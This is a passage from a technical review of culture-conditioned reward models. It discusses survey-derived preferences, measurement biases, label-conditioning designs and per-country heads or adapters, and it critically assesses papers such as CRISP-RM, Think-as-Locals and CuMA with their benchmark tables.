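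So most of the improvement would have happened even with the wrong country's survey data, probably because averaging several personas makes the model's choices less extreme. Dao-Sy and colleagues note that their distance measure gives better scores to less extreme decisions.

### Scoring well without knowing the country

In the five Cuba results, approval among people with an opinion ran from 69% in Mexico to 91% in Argentina and Chile. A model that predicted the five-country average of 83% for every country would be off by less than 7 percentage points on average, despite containing no information specific to any of them.

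*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models, whose answers for all countries lay close together, near the middle of the scale on nearly every cultural dimension. The paper therefore measures alignment by both how close a model comes to a country's survey values and how far its answers for that country are from its own global average. For a reward model, the simplest safeguard is to report the conditioned model's error next to that of a prediction that ignores country.

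A question's format can also distort the measurement. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a model's answers are closer to Brazil's or Japan's by listing the options in a different order.

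The models also did poorly when Khan and colleagues asked them to answer as people from 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Optimizing the prompt on half of the questions and human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. As in Wang's experiment, other countries' survey results predicted a country's answers better than the model's imitation did.

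Leaving out a neutral option can make indifferent respondents appear to have a preference. GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to choose which country's lives to save, but it chose "no preference" every time that option was available. Training data built only from forced choices has the same risk, because it records indifference as a preference.

These experiments tested models that answer survey questions from a prompt, and fine-tuning on surveys may make their answers more consistent. Generative reward models are the most vulnerable to the same inconsistency because they also read two options and pick one. A classifier-based reward model scores each text separately, so the order of the options can't affect its scores, but the wording of the texts can.

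### How people answer surveys

Human answers are also distorted, in ways that differ by country. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, and this tendency is stronger in some countries than in others. Suppose that opinion on a statement is evenly split in two countries, but in one of them 20% of people agree with everything. The survey would show 60% agreement in that country, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, and a reward model would learn this gap as a cultural difference. If a survey contains both a statement and its opposite, averaging agreement with the first and disagreement with the second removes the effect. People also differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale, which is another reason to merge graded options into two sides.

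Translation adds a further problem because GlobalOpinionQA stores its questions in English, while an Argentine respondent, for example, answered in Spanish. A reward model trained on this data learns to link an English sentence with reactions to a Spanish one. Human translations are not available for all the questions, so Durmus and colleagues used a language model to translate them into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the results. A developer who wants to train in local languages should get the original questionnaires where they exist.

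### From a stance to a written answer

An Argentine who approves of diplomatic relations with Cuba may still want a chatbot to explain the case against them. On one CoVal prompt, raters disagreed over whether the answer should include moral commentary, and an opinion survey has no question about that. Converting shares to rewards as described above would teach the policy to argue for the local majority's view, even though the survey doesn't show that people want this.

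Evidence that survey training carries over to open-ended answers is limited. Zhao and colleagues took 100 value-related questions from PRISM and had GPT-4o compare CultureRL's answers with those of the fine-tuned model. CultureRL won more often in most countries. But GPT-4o was given the survey-based norms when judging, so the test measures whether CultureRL's answers express those norms. No one from the nine countries read the answers.

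A model fine-tuned on survey answers can choose a country's common answer without expressing the same view when it writes a reply. One PRISM user asked whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model fine-tuned for Iraq could pick the common Iraqi answer to a survey question about family duty, but it replied to the user with a general list of considerations. CultureRL's reply said yes and appealed to Iraqi values. The user may have preferred the list.

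In a test on free text, DISCA chose among five passages that a model had already written. When the prompt did not name a country, the number of culturally typical items (foods, festivals and the like) in the chosen passages rose from 8 to 47 for one model across 288 prompts. Plain averaging of the personas gave 49. When the prompt named the country, the count fell. Mentioning more local items is also a weak sign of a better answer, and it could equally indicate stereotyping.

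A small set of real ratings can show how much a survey is worth for a particular country. The developer writes pairs of answers that express opposite views on survey questions, asks local people which answer they prefer, and fits one number $\lambda$ in

$$r_i - r_j = \lambda \,\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

If $\lambda$ is near 1, people prefer answers that match their own opinions, and the developer can use the survey gaps unchanged. If it is near 0, their opinions don't predict which answer they prefer. At 0.3, Argentina's gap of 2.28 shrinks to 0.68, and the predicted preference for the approving text drops from 91% to 66%. Estimating $\lambda$ takes far fewer ratings than training a reward model from scratch, and the developer can estimate it separately for religion, politics and family.

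Even with $\lambda$ at zero, surveys would help developers decide what to ask raters. CultureRL's filter finds questions on which countries have opposite majorities, and developers can turn these into prompts so that more ratings come from topics where a country label can help.

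## Putting the culture in the model's input

The easiest way to build a culture-conditioned reward model is to add a culture label to the model's input. The developer puts a sentence such as "The user lives in Chile" in front of each prompt and trains on preference pairs as usual. Ratings from every country train the same weights, so what the model learns from other countries can help it predict preferences in Chile, which has few ratings.

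### Text or a learned token

It matters where the label enters the model. A classifier-based reward model computes a score as $v^\top e(x, y)$, where $e(x, y)$ is its internal representation of the prompt and answer and $v$ holds the weights of the reward head. Suppose a developer adds a vector $t_c$ for each country to the representation, just before the reward head. The gap between two answers is then

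$$v^\top\big(e(x,y_1) + t_c\big) - v^\top\big(e(x,y_2) + t_c\big) = v^\top\big(e(x,y_1) - e(x,y_2)\big)$$

A country label that adds the same amount to every answer's score cancels out when the answers are compared, so the model ranks them the same way for everyone. The label has to come at the start of the text, so that the language model's layers can combine it with the words of each answer.

The label can be ordinary words or a learned token, a vector that takes the place of a word in the input and is trained like any other weight. PRISM-X gave each participant ten such vectors. A country's name brings in the language model's existing associations with that country, including stereotypes. A learned token starts without those associations, but it must be trained on ratings before it is useful, and a country outside the training data has no token.

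*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why learned vectors for individual users often perform poorly. One vector may be too small to hold complex preferences, and a language model trained mainly on ordinary text may struggle to use it. The first problem may matter less for countries, which have more ratings to learn from than individual users do. A text description of the country is still the better starting point, because it needs no extra training setup and works for any country the developer can name.

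### Getting the model to use the label

A model can ignore a label even when every training pair has one, because the label lowers the loss only on pairs where people with different labels choose differently. In the two-country example, the label cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.61. If one pair in twenty is like the pairs in that example and the countries agree on the rest, the label lowers the average loss by only about 0.004. Features such as length and correctness will lower it much more.

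Raters from different countries also need to judge the same prompts, because otherwise the model can learn one country's preferences from the topic alone.

Pitis and colleagues designed training data in which a model needs the context to predict the preferred answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 examples in pairs. Both examples in a pair have the same prompt and the same two answers, but their contexts reverse the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student writing for a nutrition class should get the answer about vitamins and history, while a student in a business competition should get the one about sales.

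When the context described the user's situation, a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 74.9% of the time before fine-tuning on these data and 96.2% afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo scored 74.8%. People agreed with the intended answer 95% of the time on a sample of 100. On Preference Bench, another data set with a context for every pair, the original reward model scored 89.4% without the context and 91.5% with it, so training on data like this would do little to teach a model to use the context.

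Even reversed pairs didn't fully solve the problem. Pitis and colleagues told the models to rate poor answers higher, then compared their choices with those of real chatbot users. A model that followed the instruction would disagree with the users most of the time, but the original reward model agreed with them on 64.8% of pairs and the fine-tuned one on 51.8%.

Developers can also describe a user or a country by showing the model some past choices. To test whether models trained this way use those choices, Wang and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in each user's history. The swapped history describes someone with the opposite taste, yet 86% of the models' correct predictions didn't change. The models did use something in the history, since adding it had raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied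 on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked.

The proposed remedy uses each past choice to adjust one of the model's weight matrices slightly, to raise scores for answers like the chosen one. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best alternatives. The swap test is worth running before using twenty Chilean choices in the prompt to represent Chile.

Real cultural reversals have to come from people in different countries judging the same pair of responses, as they do on some of Community Alignment's prompts. Generating the reversed choices with a language model would be cheaper, but the reward model would then learn to associate the culture label with the language model's stereotypes.

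### When the country is unknown

If every training pair has a country label, the model never learns how to score answers for a user whose country is unknown. A simple fix is to replace the label with "country unknown" at random, say one time in ten. A pair that loses its label in one pass over the data can keep it in the next, so the model can learn from it both with and without the label.

Under the "unknown" label, the model learns the annotators' pooled preference, so its scores under that label depend on which annotators the developer hired, as a global reward model's scores do. The developer can correct for this by choosing which pairs lose their label. If half of the unidentified users probably live in country B, half of the unlabelled pairs should come from there too.

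Pitis and colleagues provide the closest evidence that one model can work both with and without a label. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of pairs with and without a context. When they tested it without any context, it scored within half a percentage point of the original on two general benchmarks and 2 points higher on a third. They did not use country labels or vary the proportion of pairs without a context, so a developer would have to find a good proportion by trial.

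A model without a label still favours some users over others. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each of them would. Without a profile, their model agreed with one user 78% of the time and with another only 31%. Average agreement rose from 53% without a profile to 64% when GPT-4 Turbo inferred one from two of the user's choices, 76% when it used 32 choices, and 80% with the true profile. Real people are much less consistent than invented ones, so a few of their choices would probably help less.

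### CRISP-RM: from written norms to preference pairs

Yuan and colleagues published CRISP-RM in September 2026. The model takes text containing the name of one of 19 cultures, a social scene, a question about what to do and an answer, and returns one score.

The 1,636 written norms behind its preference pairs come from NormAd, CulturalBench and FORK. The norms in NormAd were already written as rules, and a language model extracted rules from the quiz questions and correct answers in the other two. GPT-5.5 then proposed up to three settings for each norm, specifying the time, the place and how the people are related. For each setting, a question generator wrote a scene and a question about what the main character should do. The scene makes the norm relevant without stating it.

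Some of these drafts revealed the norm or left out the clues needed to infer it. Five GPT-5.5 agents therefore checked and revised each scene:

1. One agent answers the question without seeing the norm.
2. A second agent, which has the norm, checks whether the action is appropriate, whether the scene contains enough evidence for it, whether the first agent found the right norm, whether its reasoning supports the action, and whether the scene gives the norm away.
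3. If the scene reveals the norm, or the first agent got the action or the norm wrong, two more agents plan a revision and rewrite the scene.
4. If only the evidence or the reasoning is weak, the fifth agent gives advice and the first agent tries again.

Fixed rules determine which of these steps to take, and a scene that still fails after five rounds is discarded. The process produced 4,430 scenes. Yuan and colleagues then limited the test set to norms from NormAd, which left 4,192 scenes: 3,521 for training, 449 for validation and 222 for the test set, NormCompass. No norm appears in more than one of the three sets.

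After deduplication, only 10 of 1,629 norms had no scene, so GPT-5.5 could infer nearly all the norms, at least after the agents had improved the clues. CRISP-RM mostly teaches a small model to make judgments that a large one can already make.

To get answers of varying quality, Yuan and colleagues collected responses from ten language models and generated others that were deliberately better or worse. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored every answer from 1 to 5, using the norm as a reference. An appropriate action that the person could carry out earns a 5, while a vague answer earns at most a 3. Two answers to the same scene form a preference pair if their scores differ, with up to eight pairs per scene. A pair scored 5 and 4 counts the same as a pair scored 5 and 1. The researchers trained two reward models on these pairs, starting from Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

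These pairs do not force the model to use the label. Each scene belongs to one culture, so no preference reverses when the label changes, and the clues in a scene may be enough to predict the preference without the culture's name. Yuan and colleagues report no test in which they removed or swapped the label.

### CRISP-RM in best-of-N and in training

In the best-of-N test, six language models each wrote 16 answers to every scene, and each reward model picked one answer from the first 8 or from all 16. Yuan and colleagues also ran the test on CultureForest, another benchmark of open questions about social norms. The general reward models in the table were trained on ordinary preference data.

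| Who picks the answer | NormCompass, N = 8 | NormCompass, N = 16 | CultureForest, N = 8 | CultureForest, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 3.60 | 56.93 | 56.93 |
| Skywork V2, 4B, general | 3.70 | 3.71 | 56.01 | 55.37 |
| INF-ORM, 70B, general | 3.82 | 3.83 | 55.95 | 55.44 |
| CRISP-RM, 0.6B | 3.84 | 3.87 | 58.66 | 58.89 |
| CRISP-RM, 4B | 3.89 | 3.92 | 59.54 | 60.23 |

When choosing from eight answers, the larger CRISP-RM scored 3.89 on NormCompass, compared with 3.82 for a general model with 70 billion parameters. This lead is small, since two sets of random picks from the same language model's answers differed by as much as 0.06. But CRISP-RM was ahead on the answers of five of the six language models, with both 8 and 16 answers. On CultureForest, all seven general reward models that Yuan and colleagues tested did worse than random choice.

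The researchers then used the 4B model as the reward for GRPO. They also added a second reward, norm grounding supervision. A separate classifier sees the norm, the policy's answer and the reasons the policy gives, and estimates the probability that the reasons rest on the right norm. The total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}} = \tilde r_{\text{CRISP}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{grounding}}$$

where $\tilde r_{\text{CRISP}}$ is the CRISP-RM score rescaled to between 0 and 1. Values of 0.1 or 0.2 for $\lambda$ were usually close to the best. The policy doesn't need the written norm after training.

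| Policy | Benchmark | Before training | CRISP-RM | CRISP-RM and norm grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | NormCompass | 3.27 | 3.69 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | CultureForest | 56.18 | 57.60 | 60.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | NormCompass | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | CultureForest | 60.07 | 60.08 | 58.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | NormCompass | 2.29 | 3.02 | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | CultureForest | 39.93 | 51.79 | 53.72 |

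The gain on CultureForest disappeared for Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three policies. Norm grounding lowered its score, which Yuan and colleagues attribute mainly to answers in the wrong format. Even among correctly formatted answers, the score barely rose, from 60.69 before training to 60.87 with CRISP-RM and 61.24 with both rewards. Formatting also explains part of the DeepSeek model's improvement on NormCompass, which shrinks from 0.73 to 0.42 when only valid answers count.

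Training helped most on scenes where the policy had originally missed the norm, raising average answer quality from 2.29 to 3.17 with CRISP-RM. Where the policy had already recognized the norm clearly, quality fell from 4.77 to 4.44, or to 4.63 with norm grounding. Some of this pattern would appear even if training had no effect, because Yuan and colleagues grouped the scenes by a single response from the original policy. The best group therefore includes some lucky responses that a second attempt would be unlikely to match.

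### The same evaluator for training and testing

GPT-5.6 Sol produced both the training scores and the NormCompass scores, using the same 1-to-5 scale and the norm as a reference each time. NormCompass therefore tests CRISP-RM on new scenes and norms, but with the same judge. A reward model that learned only that GPT-5.6 Sol gives higher scores to firm, specific advice would do well on NormCompass without learning anything about the 19 cultures.

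Yuan and colleagues checked the evaluator, GPT-5.6 Sol, against two people who scored 100 responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two people agreed with each other at 0.70 and with the evaluator at 0.73. So the evaluator applies the written norms about as consistently as a person does. But the annotators also saw the norm, so the check does not establish that the norm is accurate or that people in the culture would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

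They also tested whether CRISP-RM only rewards polite, fluent writing. Each test set has three answers of similar tone and length: one follows the norm, one is too generic to commit to an action, and one recommends the opposite action. The general reward models often failed to tell the first from the last, and CRISP-RM did better. In one scene, a colleague receives a farewell gift at a German workplace, where people customarily open gifts in front of the group. The general models preferred the answer that suggested thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. This is good evidence that CRISP-RM learned more than style, although GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote these answers and selected the 71 sets used in the test.

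CultureForest is a more independent test, because its own verifier compares each answer with three norms. CRISP-RM still beat random choice on it in best-of-N, and training with CRISP-RM improved two of the three policies. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.24 on NormCompass but did not improve on CultureForest, so at least some of the gains on NormCompass probably come from learning what GPT-5.6 Sol rewards.

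### Think-as-Locals: writing criteria before judging

Zhang and colleagues (not the group that built Community Alignment) presented Think-as-Locals, a generative reward model, at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. Given a prompt and two answers, it writes a list of weighted criteria, uses them to compare the answers and names the better one. Its instructions call for cultural awareness where relevant but have no field for a country. The model has to infer the culture from the prompt's language and content, so it may be unable to tell whether a Spanish prompt that mentions no place comes from Spain or Mexico.

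The researchers trained the reward model itself with GRPO, sampling eight judgments for each preference pair and rewarding each one in two ways. The first part is +1 for the correct verdict and −1 for the wrong one. The second part measures whether the written criteria made the correct verdict more likely:

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{|j|}\sum_{t \in j}\Big[\ln p(j_t \mid \text{prompt, answers, criteria}) - \ln p(j_t \mid \text{prompt, answers})\Big]$$

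Here $j$ is the correct verdict and the sum runs over its tokens. If the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 50% without criteria and 80% after writing them, the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. If the criteria lower the probability to 30%, the reward is −0.51. The reward is positive whenever the criteria make the correct verdict more likely, even if they describe the culture inaccurately.

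Zhang and colleagues tested the model in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese on two benchmarks. CARB, which they created, tests cultural awareness, and choosing at random scores 25% on it. M-RewardBench is a translated test of general ability.

| Starting model | CARB, before training | CARB, after | M-RewardBench, before | M-RewardBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.6 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
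| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.6 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.4 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 89.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.0 | 66.7 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7 | 49.9 | 66.8 | 74.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.1 | 46.6 | 58.5 | 65.8 |

Larger Qwen models did better after training, even though the researchers trained all the weights only at 7B. For the other two sizes they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The starting model mattered more than size. Gemma, Llama and Mistral gained 7 to 9 points on CARB, about half as much as the Qwen models, and Llama and Mistral still finished below the untrained 7B Qwen.

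Most of the 7B Qwen model's 16-point gain seems to come from the training data. When the researchers retrained RM-R1, another reasoning reward model of the same size, on comparable data, it scored 75.5. That leaves about 3 points for the criteria and the new reward. Nearly half of the 34,652 training pairs were built the same way as CARB, with the bad answers written from mismatched cultural references. A model could learn to recognize such answers, which would help on CARB but not with real users.

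In the ablation, removing the reward for correct verdicts caused the largest drop in accuracy. Removing the reward for criteria made the model's judgments more random and their length more erratic, so that reward seems mainly to stabilize training.

Think-as-Locals is also slower than CRISP-RM. To pick the best of 16 answers, it needs 15 written comparisons in a knockout tournament, while CRISP-RM scores each answer once.

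### What a builder can do with a norm judge

Both systems judge whether an answer fits a norm, and neither predicts which answer a sample of people in a country would prefer. The score gaps from CRISP-RM look like the ones in the two-country example, but a gap of 0.85 under the label "Germany" estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol would rank the first answer higher 70% of the time, not that 70% of Germans would. Think-as-Locals comes closer to human judgment, because about a third of its training pairs come from ratings by native annotators. But the annotators rated how well answers matched cultural expectations, rather than choosing the answer they would want.

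A norm judge suits questions about how to behave in a particular place, such as whether to open a gift or how much to tip. CRISP-RM's score means little for other requests, such as shortening an email, because its training data contained only social scenes. A developer therefore also needs a general reward model and a way to recognize the prompts where the norm score should count. Even on norm questions, the score can penalize advice that many local people would welcome.

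A developer who wants to predict preferences can keep the simple input design but train on real raters' choices, using shared prompts and sometimes dropping the culture label. CRISP-RM is also worth testing on Community Alignment, which contains real choices from India, Italy and the United States, three of CRISP-RM's 19 cultures. If CRISP-RM with the right label predicts those choices no better than a global reward model, it should be used only to check norms.

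## Using separate adapters and reward heads for each culture

A country label in the prompt may have no effect on a reward model's scores, because the model uses the same weights for every country. A developer can instead give each country some weights of its own and use the label to select them. Designs range from a handful of these weights per country to several million. The developer has to estimate them from ratings, so the right number depends on how many ratings there are.

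### A head or an adapter for each country

The smallest change is a separate reward head for each country. All countries share the backbone (the layers below the head), which turns a prompt and an answer into the representation $e(x,y)$. Country $c$ then applies its own weights $v_c$, and the gap between two answers is

$$r(x,y_1,c) - r(x,y_2,c) = v_c^\top\big(e(x,y_1) - e(x,y_2)\big)$$

Giving each culture its own reward head can change the difference in reward between two answers, because each head has its own weights for the features of an answer. A country vector added just before a shared linear head adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cancels out of the difference.

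In Llama 3.1 8B, each head has 4,096 weights, one for each number in the representation. Even that is a lot for most countries in PRISM, where about 27 raters making 20 comparisons each would supply 540 preference pairs. With more weights than pairs, a head trained from scratch can usually fit every training choice perfectly, even if the raters chose at random. The developer therefore has to keep each country's head close to a global one.

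A head can only reweight what the backbone already represents, so if the representation doesn't separate formal answers from informal ones, no head can learn to prefer one over the other. An adapter changes the backbone. LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. A square matrix of width 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have $4{,}096 \times 8$ weights each, or 65,536 together, 16 times as many as a head has. Adapters normally cover many matrices. The table assumes two square matrices in each of 32 layers.

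| Design | Shared trainable weights | Extra weights per country |
|---|---|---|
| One head per country | none | 4,096 |
| Heads mixed from 8 shared components | 32,768 | 8 |
| One rank-8 adapter per country | none | 4.2 million |
| 8 rank-8 adapters and a router | 33.6 million, plus the router | none |
| A network that generates adapters | the generating network | none |

### Heads built from shared components

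Countries that differ on formality probably also differ on a few other things, such as directness or how much religion belongs in an answer. If a few such components explain most of the disagreement, each country's head can be a mixture of them:

$$v_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ck}\, a_k$$

The component vectors $a_k$ are trained on everyone's ratings, and each country needs only its own $K$ mixing weights. Researchers developed this design for individual users, but the mathematics is the same for countries.

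Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, trained the components and the backbone together on pairs labeled with rater IDs. To add a new user, they fit only the mixing weights, which is a logistic regression with no bad local optima.

They tested the method on invented users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. With 32 or more components, the model adapted well to a new user from 30 pairs. With ten pairs, it predicted about 70% of a new user's choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same ten pairs in the prompt, which may be because the invented tastes were arbitrary. The researchers also used existing reward models in place of users, keeping only the examples on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. On these examples,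 the adapted model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases.

In one comparison, they refit the last layer of a pooled model for each user, and this did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Training on pooled ratings had apparently produced features that didn't separate the users. Adding country heads to a finished global reward model could fail for the same reason.

Barreto and colleagues also derived how far a model's training loss can stray from its loss on the whole population. With $m$ raters and $n$ pairs from each, the main term of their bound is

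$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one rater's pairs, $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss across raters, and $g$ depends only on the confidence level. More pairs per rater shrink the first term but leave the second untouched. If countries take the place of raters, the formula suggests that components learned from the five countries of Community Alignment may suit a sixth badly, however many choices each of the five supplies. The researchers add that when everyone agrees, distinguishing between users generally raises the amount of data needed.

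In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) proposed almost the same architecture at the same time. They froze a trained reward model and learned the components on top of its 4,096-number representation. Their mixing weights must be positive and sum to 1, so a user can't put a negative weight on a "formality" component. The two-country example would therefore need one component for formality and another for informality.

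LoRe was trained on 643 people from PRISM and tested on 643 others, using about four pairs from each person to fit the weights. It predicted 71.0% of the new people's choices, against 61.0% for a pooled head. That is a large gain from four pairs, and it conflicts with two other results. Barreto and colleagues gained nothing by refitting a pooled model's last layer. Eldagla and colleagues, who also used an existing reward model's representation, found that fitting weights to five pairs made predictions worse. On summaries of Reddit posts, LoRe led by 2.4 points when it had 50 pairs from each new person and its components were trained on 150 pairs from each training rater. A developer should reproduce the PRISM result before relying on it.

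*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward head with a distance in a learned space. Each user has an ideal point in that space, a mixture of a few prototypes that all users share, and prefers the answer closer to it. This can represent someone who wants a moderately formal answer and dislikes both extremes, while a linear head's score only rises or falls steadily as each feature in the representation increases.

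The researchers added colour filters to pictures and gave two groups opposite tastes in colour. On this data, the method raised accuracy from 75.4% with one shared preference to 95.2%. On real ratings of Reddit summaries, accuracy barely changed, from 59.28% with one prototype to 59.66% with five. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the company that collected the ratings had kept only raters who agreed sufficiently with its own researchers. A vendor who removes "unreliable" annotators from a cultural data set in this way could erase the differences that the heads should learn. In simulations, several prototypes also did worse than one when each user had supplied too few pairs.

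Low-rank sharing also works with larger modules. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies LoRA to all users' reward models together rather than to each separately, so that they can share structure when each user has little data.

An earlier method has no separate weights for any group. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, attached an independent transformer to a language model. It reads some of a group's known preferences and predicts which outputs the group will prefer. Training on several groups taught it to pick up a new group's preferences from a few examples. On three tasks about human opinions, it was more accurate than prompting or fine-tuning and needed fewer preferences from each group. (The method is unrelated to GRPO.)

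### How CuMA routes a user to adapters

CuMA, which Sun and colleagues published in January 2026, doesn't assign adapters to countries. It trains eight adapters, called experts, and a router that learns which of them to use for each user and each piece of text. The vector for the user's profile, $e_d$, has 1,024 numbers and comes from a frozen text-embedding model. At each adapted layer, the router joins this vector to the hidden state $h$ of the current token and computes one score per expert:

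$$s = W_r\,[h \oplus e_d]$$

(In the experiments, a small two-layer network took the place of the single matrix $W_r$.) The two experts with the highest scores stay active, and a softmax over those two gives their weights $g_i$. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. The layer's output is then

$$h' = W_0 h + \sum_i g_i\, B_i A_i h$$

The base model stays frozen, and only the experts and the router train. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on the answer that a person with the given profile chose. A second stage uses DPO or GRPO on the two data sets with written answers, Community Alignment and PRISM. For GRPO, GPT-4o reads the profile and compares each new answer with the base model's, awarding 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Both stages add a small balancing penalty that discourages the router from sending everything to the same experts:

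$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is how often the router selects expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability it gives that expert. If the $f_i$ and the $P_i$ each sum to 1 across experts, the penalty is 1 when the router uses all eight experts equally and 8 when it always selects the same expert with probability 1.

The comparison covers dense methods, which use one set of weights for everyone, and MixLoRA and HydraLoRA, which route between adapters based only on the meaning of the text. The scores are accuracies in predicting a person's survey answer (WorldValuesBench) or preferred chatbot answer (Community Alignment, where chance is 25%).

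| Method | WorldValuesBench, Llama 3.1 8B | WorldValuesBench, Qwen3 8B | Community Alignment, Llama 3.1 8B | Community Alignment, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt, no training | 37.06% | 34.92% | 26.10% | 32.80% |
| One LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 34.30% | 40.06% | 38.53% | 38.53% |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.25% | 45.54% | 45.15% | 49.50% |
| MixLoRA | 45.20% | 43.50% | 46.80% | 51.50% |
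| HydraLoRA | 46.50% | 45.36% | 47.90% | 52.80% |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 48.90% | 49.02% | 50.12% | 55.40% |
| CuMA, rank 64 | 50.46% | 50.64% | 52.45% | 57.20% |

CuMA scores highest in every comparison, beating full fine-tuning by about 5 points on WorldValuesBench and 7 to 8 on Community Alignment. Some baseline figures look doubtful. With Llama, the single LoRA adapter did worse on the survey questions than the untrained model with a profile in its prompt, which suggests poor tuning. The adapter's Community Alignment score is also identical to two decimal places for two different base models, which looks like a copying error.

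The rank-8 version of CuMA also has less adapter capacity than it seems, because about three quarters of its trainable weights are in the router. CuMA's trainable weights equal 1.53% of the base model's weight count at rank 8 and 4.15% at rank 64. The experts' size grows in proportion to rank and the router's doesn't, so at rank 8 the eight experts must account for about 0.37% and the router for the other 1.16%. The eight experts together are therefore as large as the single LoRA adapter.

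### Did the other models know who the user was?

If the dense baselines never saw the user's profile, CuMA's lead could come just from having more information. Sun and colleagues don't explicitly say whether the baselines saw it. Their prompt templates put the profile in the system prompt for all three data sets, but their formulas for the dense model include it in one place and omit it in another. An ablation on Qwen3 suggests that the baselines did see it. CuMA without routing or the profile scored 32.15%, about the same as the untrained model, whereas full fine-tuning reached 45.54%, which would be hard to do without the profile.

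Two further ablations on Qwen3 separate the effect of the profile text in the prompt from the effect of routing by profile. Accuracy fell from 50.64% to 47.08% when the profile was hidden from the router but kept in the prompt, and to 44.26% when it was removed from the prompt but kept in the router. So the text label added 6.4 points and routing by profile added 3.6. The 3.6-point gain is the fairest estimate of what modules add to a label, and it is smaller than the headline gap.

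Sun and colleagues also tested CuMA on unseen groups within countries it had trained on. They removed some combinations of attributes, such as a particular age, gender and education level, from a country's training data and kept its other respondents. CuMA's accuracy on the removed profiles was 48.10%, a loss of 2.5 points. The loss is small enough to rule out the worst kind of memorizing, in which a model recognizes individual respondents by their profile. But the test gives little evidence of how accurate CuMA would be for Slovenia if the training data included no Slovenians.

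The baselines lost much more. LoRA fell by 7.7 points to 32.40%, and P-Tuning v2, which trains input vectors, fell by 14.5 points to 30.50%, slightly below the untrained model. This is strange, because a model that had learned only the average opinion, as Sun and colleagues believe dense models do, should lose very little on new combinations of familiar attributes.

They cite the router's behaviour as further evidence that it learned cultural structure. Its choices of experts for 65 countries form clusters resembling those of the Inglehart–Welzel map of values. But the frozen text encoder already places similar descriptions near each other, so some clustering would appear even without the survey answers. Different groups shared 76.4% of their experts on mathematics questions and 18.2% on value questions. If each group's two experts were picked at random from eight, the overlap would be 18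 to 25%, depending on how it is counted. The groups therefore shared no more experts on value questions than chance would give, although one would expect related cultures to share more.

### The theorem behind CuMA

CuMA's theoretical argument is a theorem about "mean collapse". Suppose two groups' preferences form two bell curves in a space with $m$ dimensions, centred at $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The single bell curve that best fits both is centred at the weighted average $\pi_1\mu_1 + \pi_2\mu_2$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the groups' shares of the population. If the two centres are far apart, almost nobody in either group is near that average. Sun and colleagues assume that the squared distance between the centres, measured in units of the variation within groups, is much larger than $m$.

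The between-country share $\rho$ gives a way to check this. If the $m$ features vary independently and each has the same share, the expected squared distance between two randomly chosen countries is

$$\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho}\, m$$

At a share of 0.1 this is $0.22m$. It reaches $m$ only when the share is one third, which is above the average for any topic in the World Values Survey, and it would be "much larger than $m$" only at a share well beyond that. At a share of 0.1, the average of the two countries is only about 3% further from a typical person than that person's own country average is.

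The theorem also doesn't apply to a dense model that receives the profile, because such a model can give each group a different average. And a language model choosing among answer letters isn't limited to a single bell curve, so it can put 45% on each of two opposite answers.

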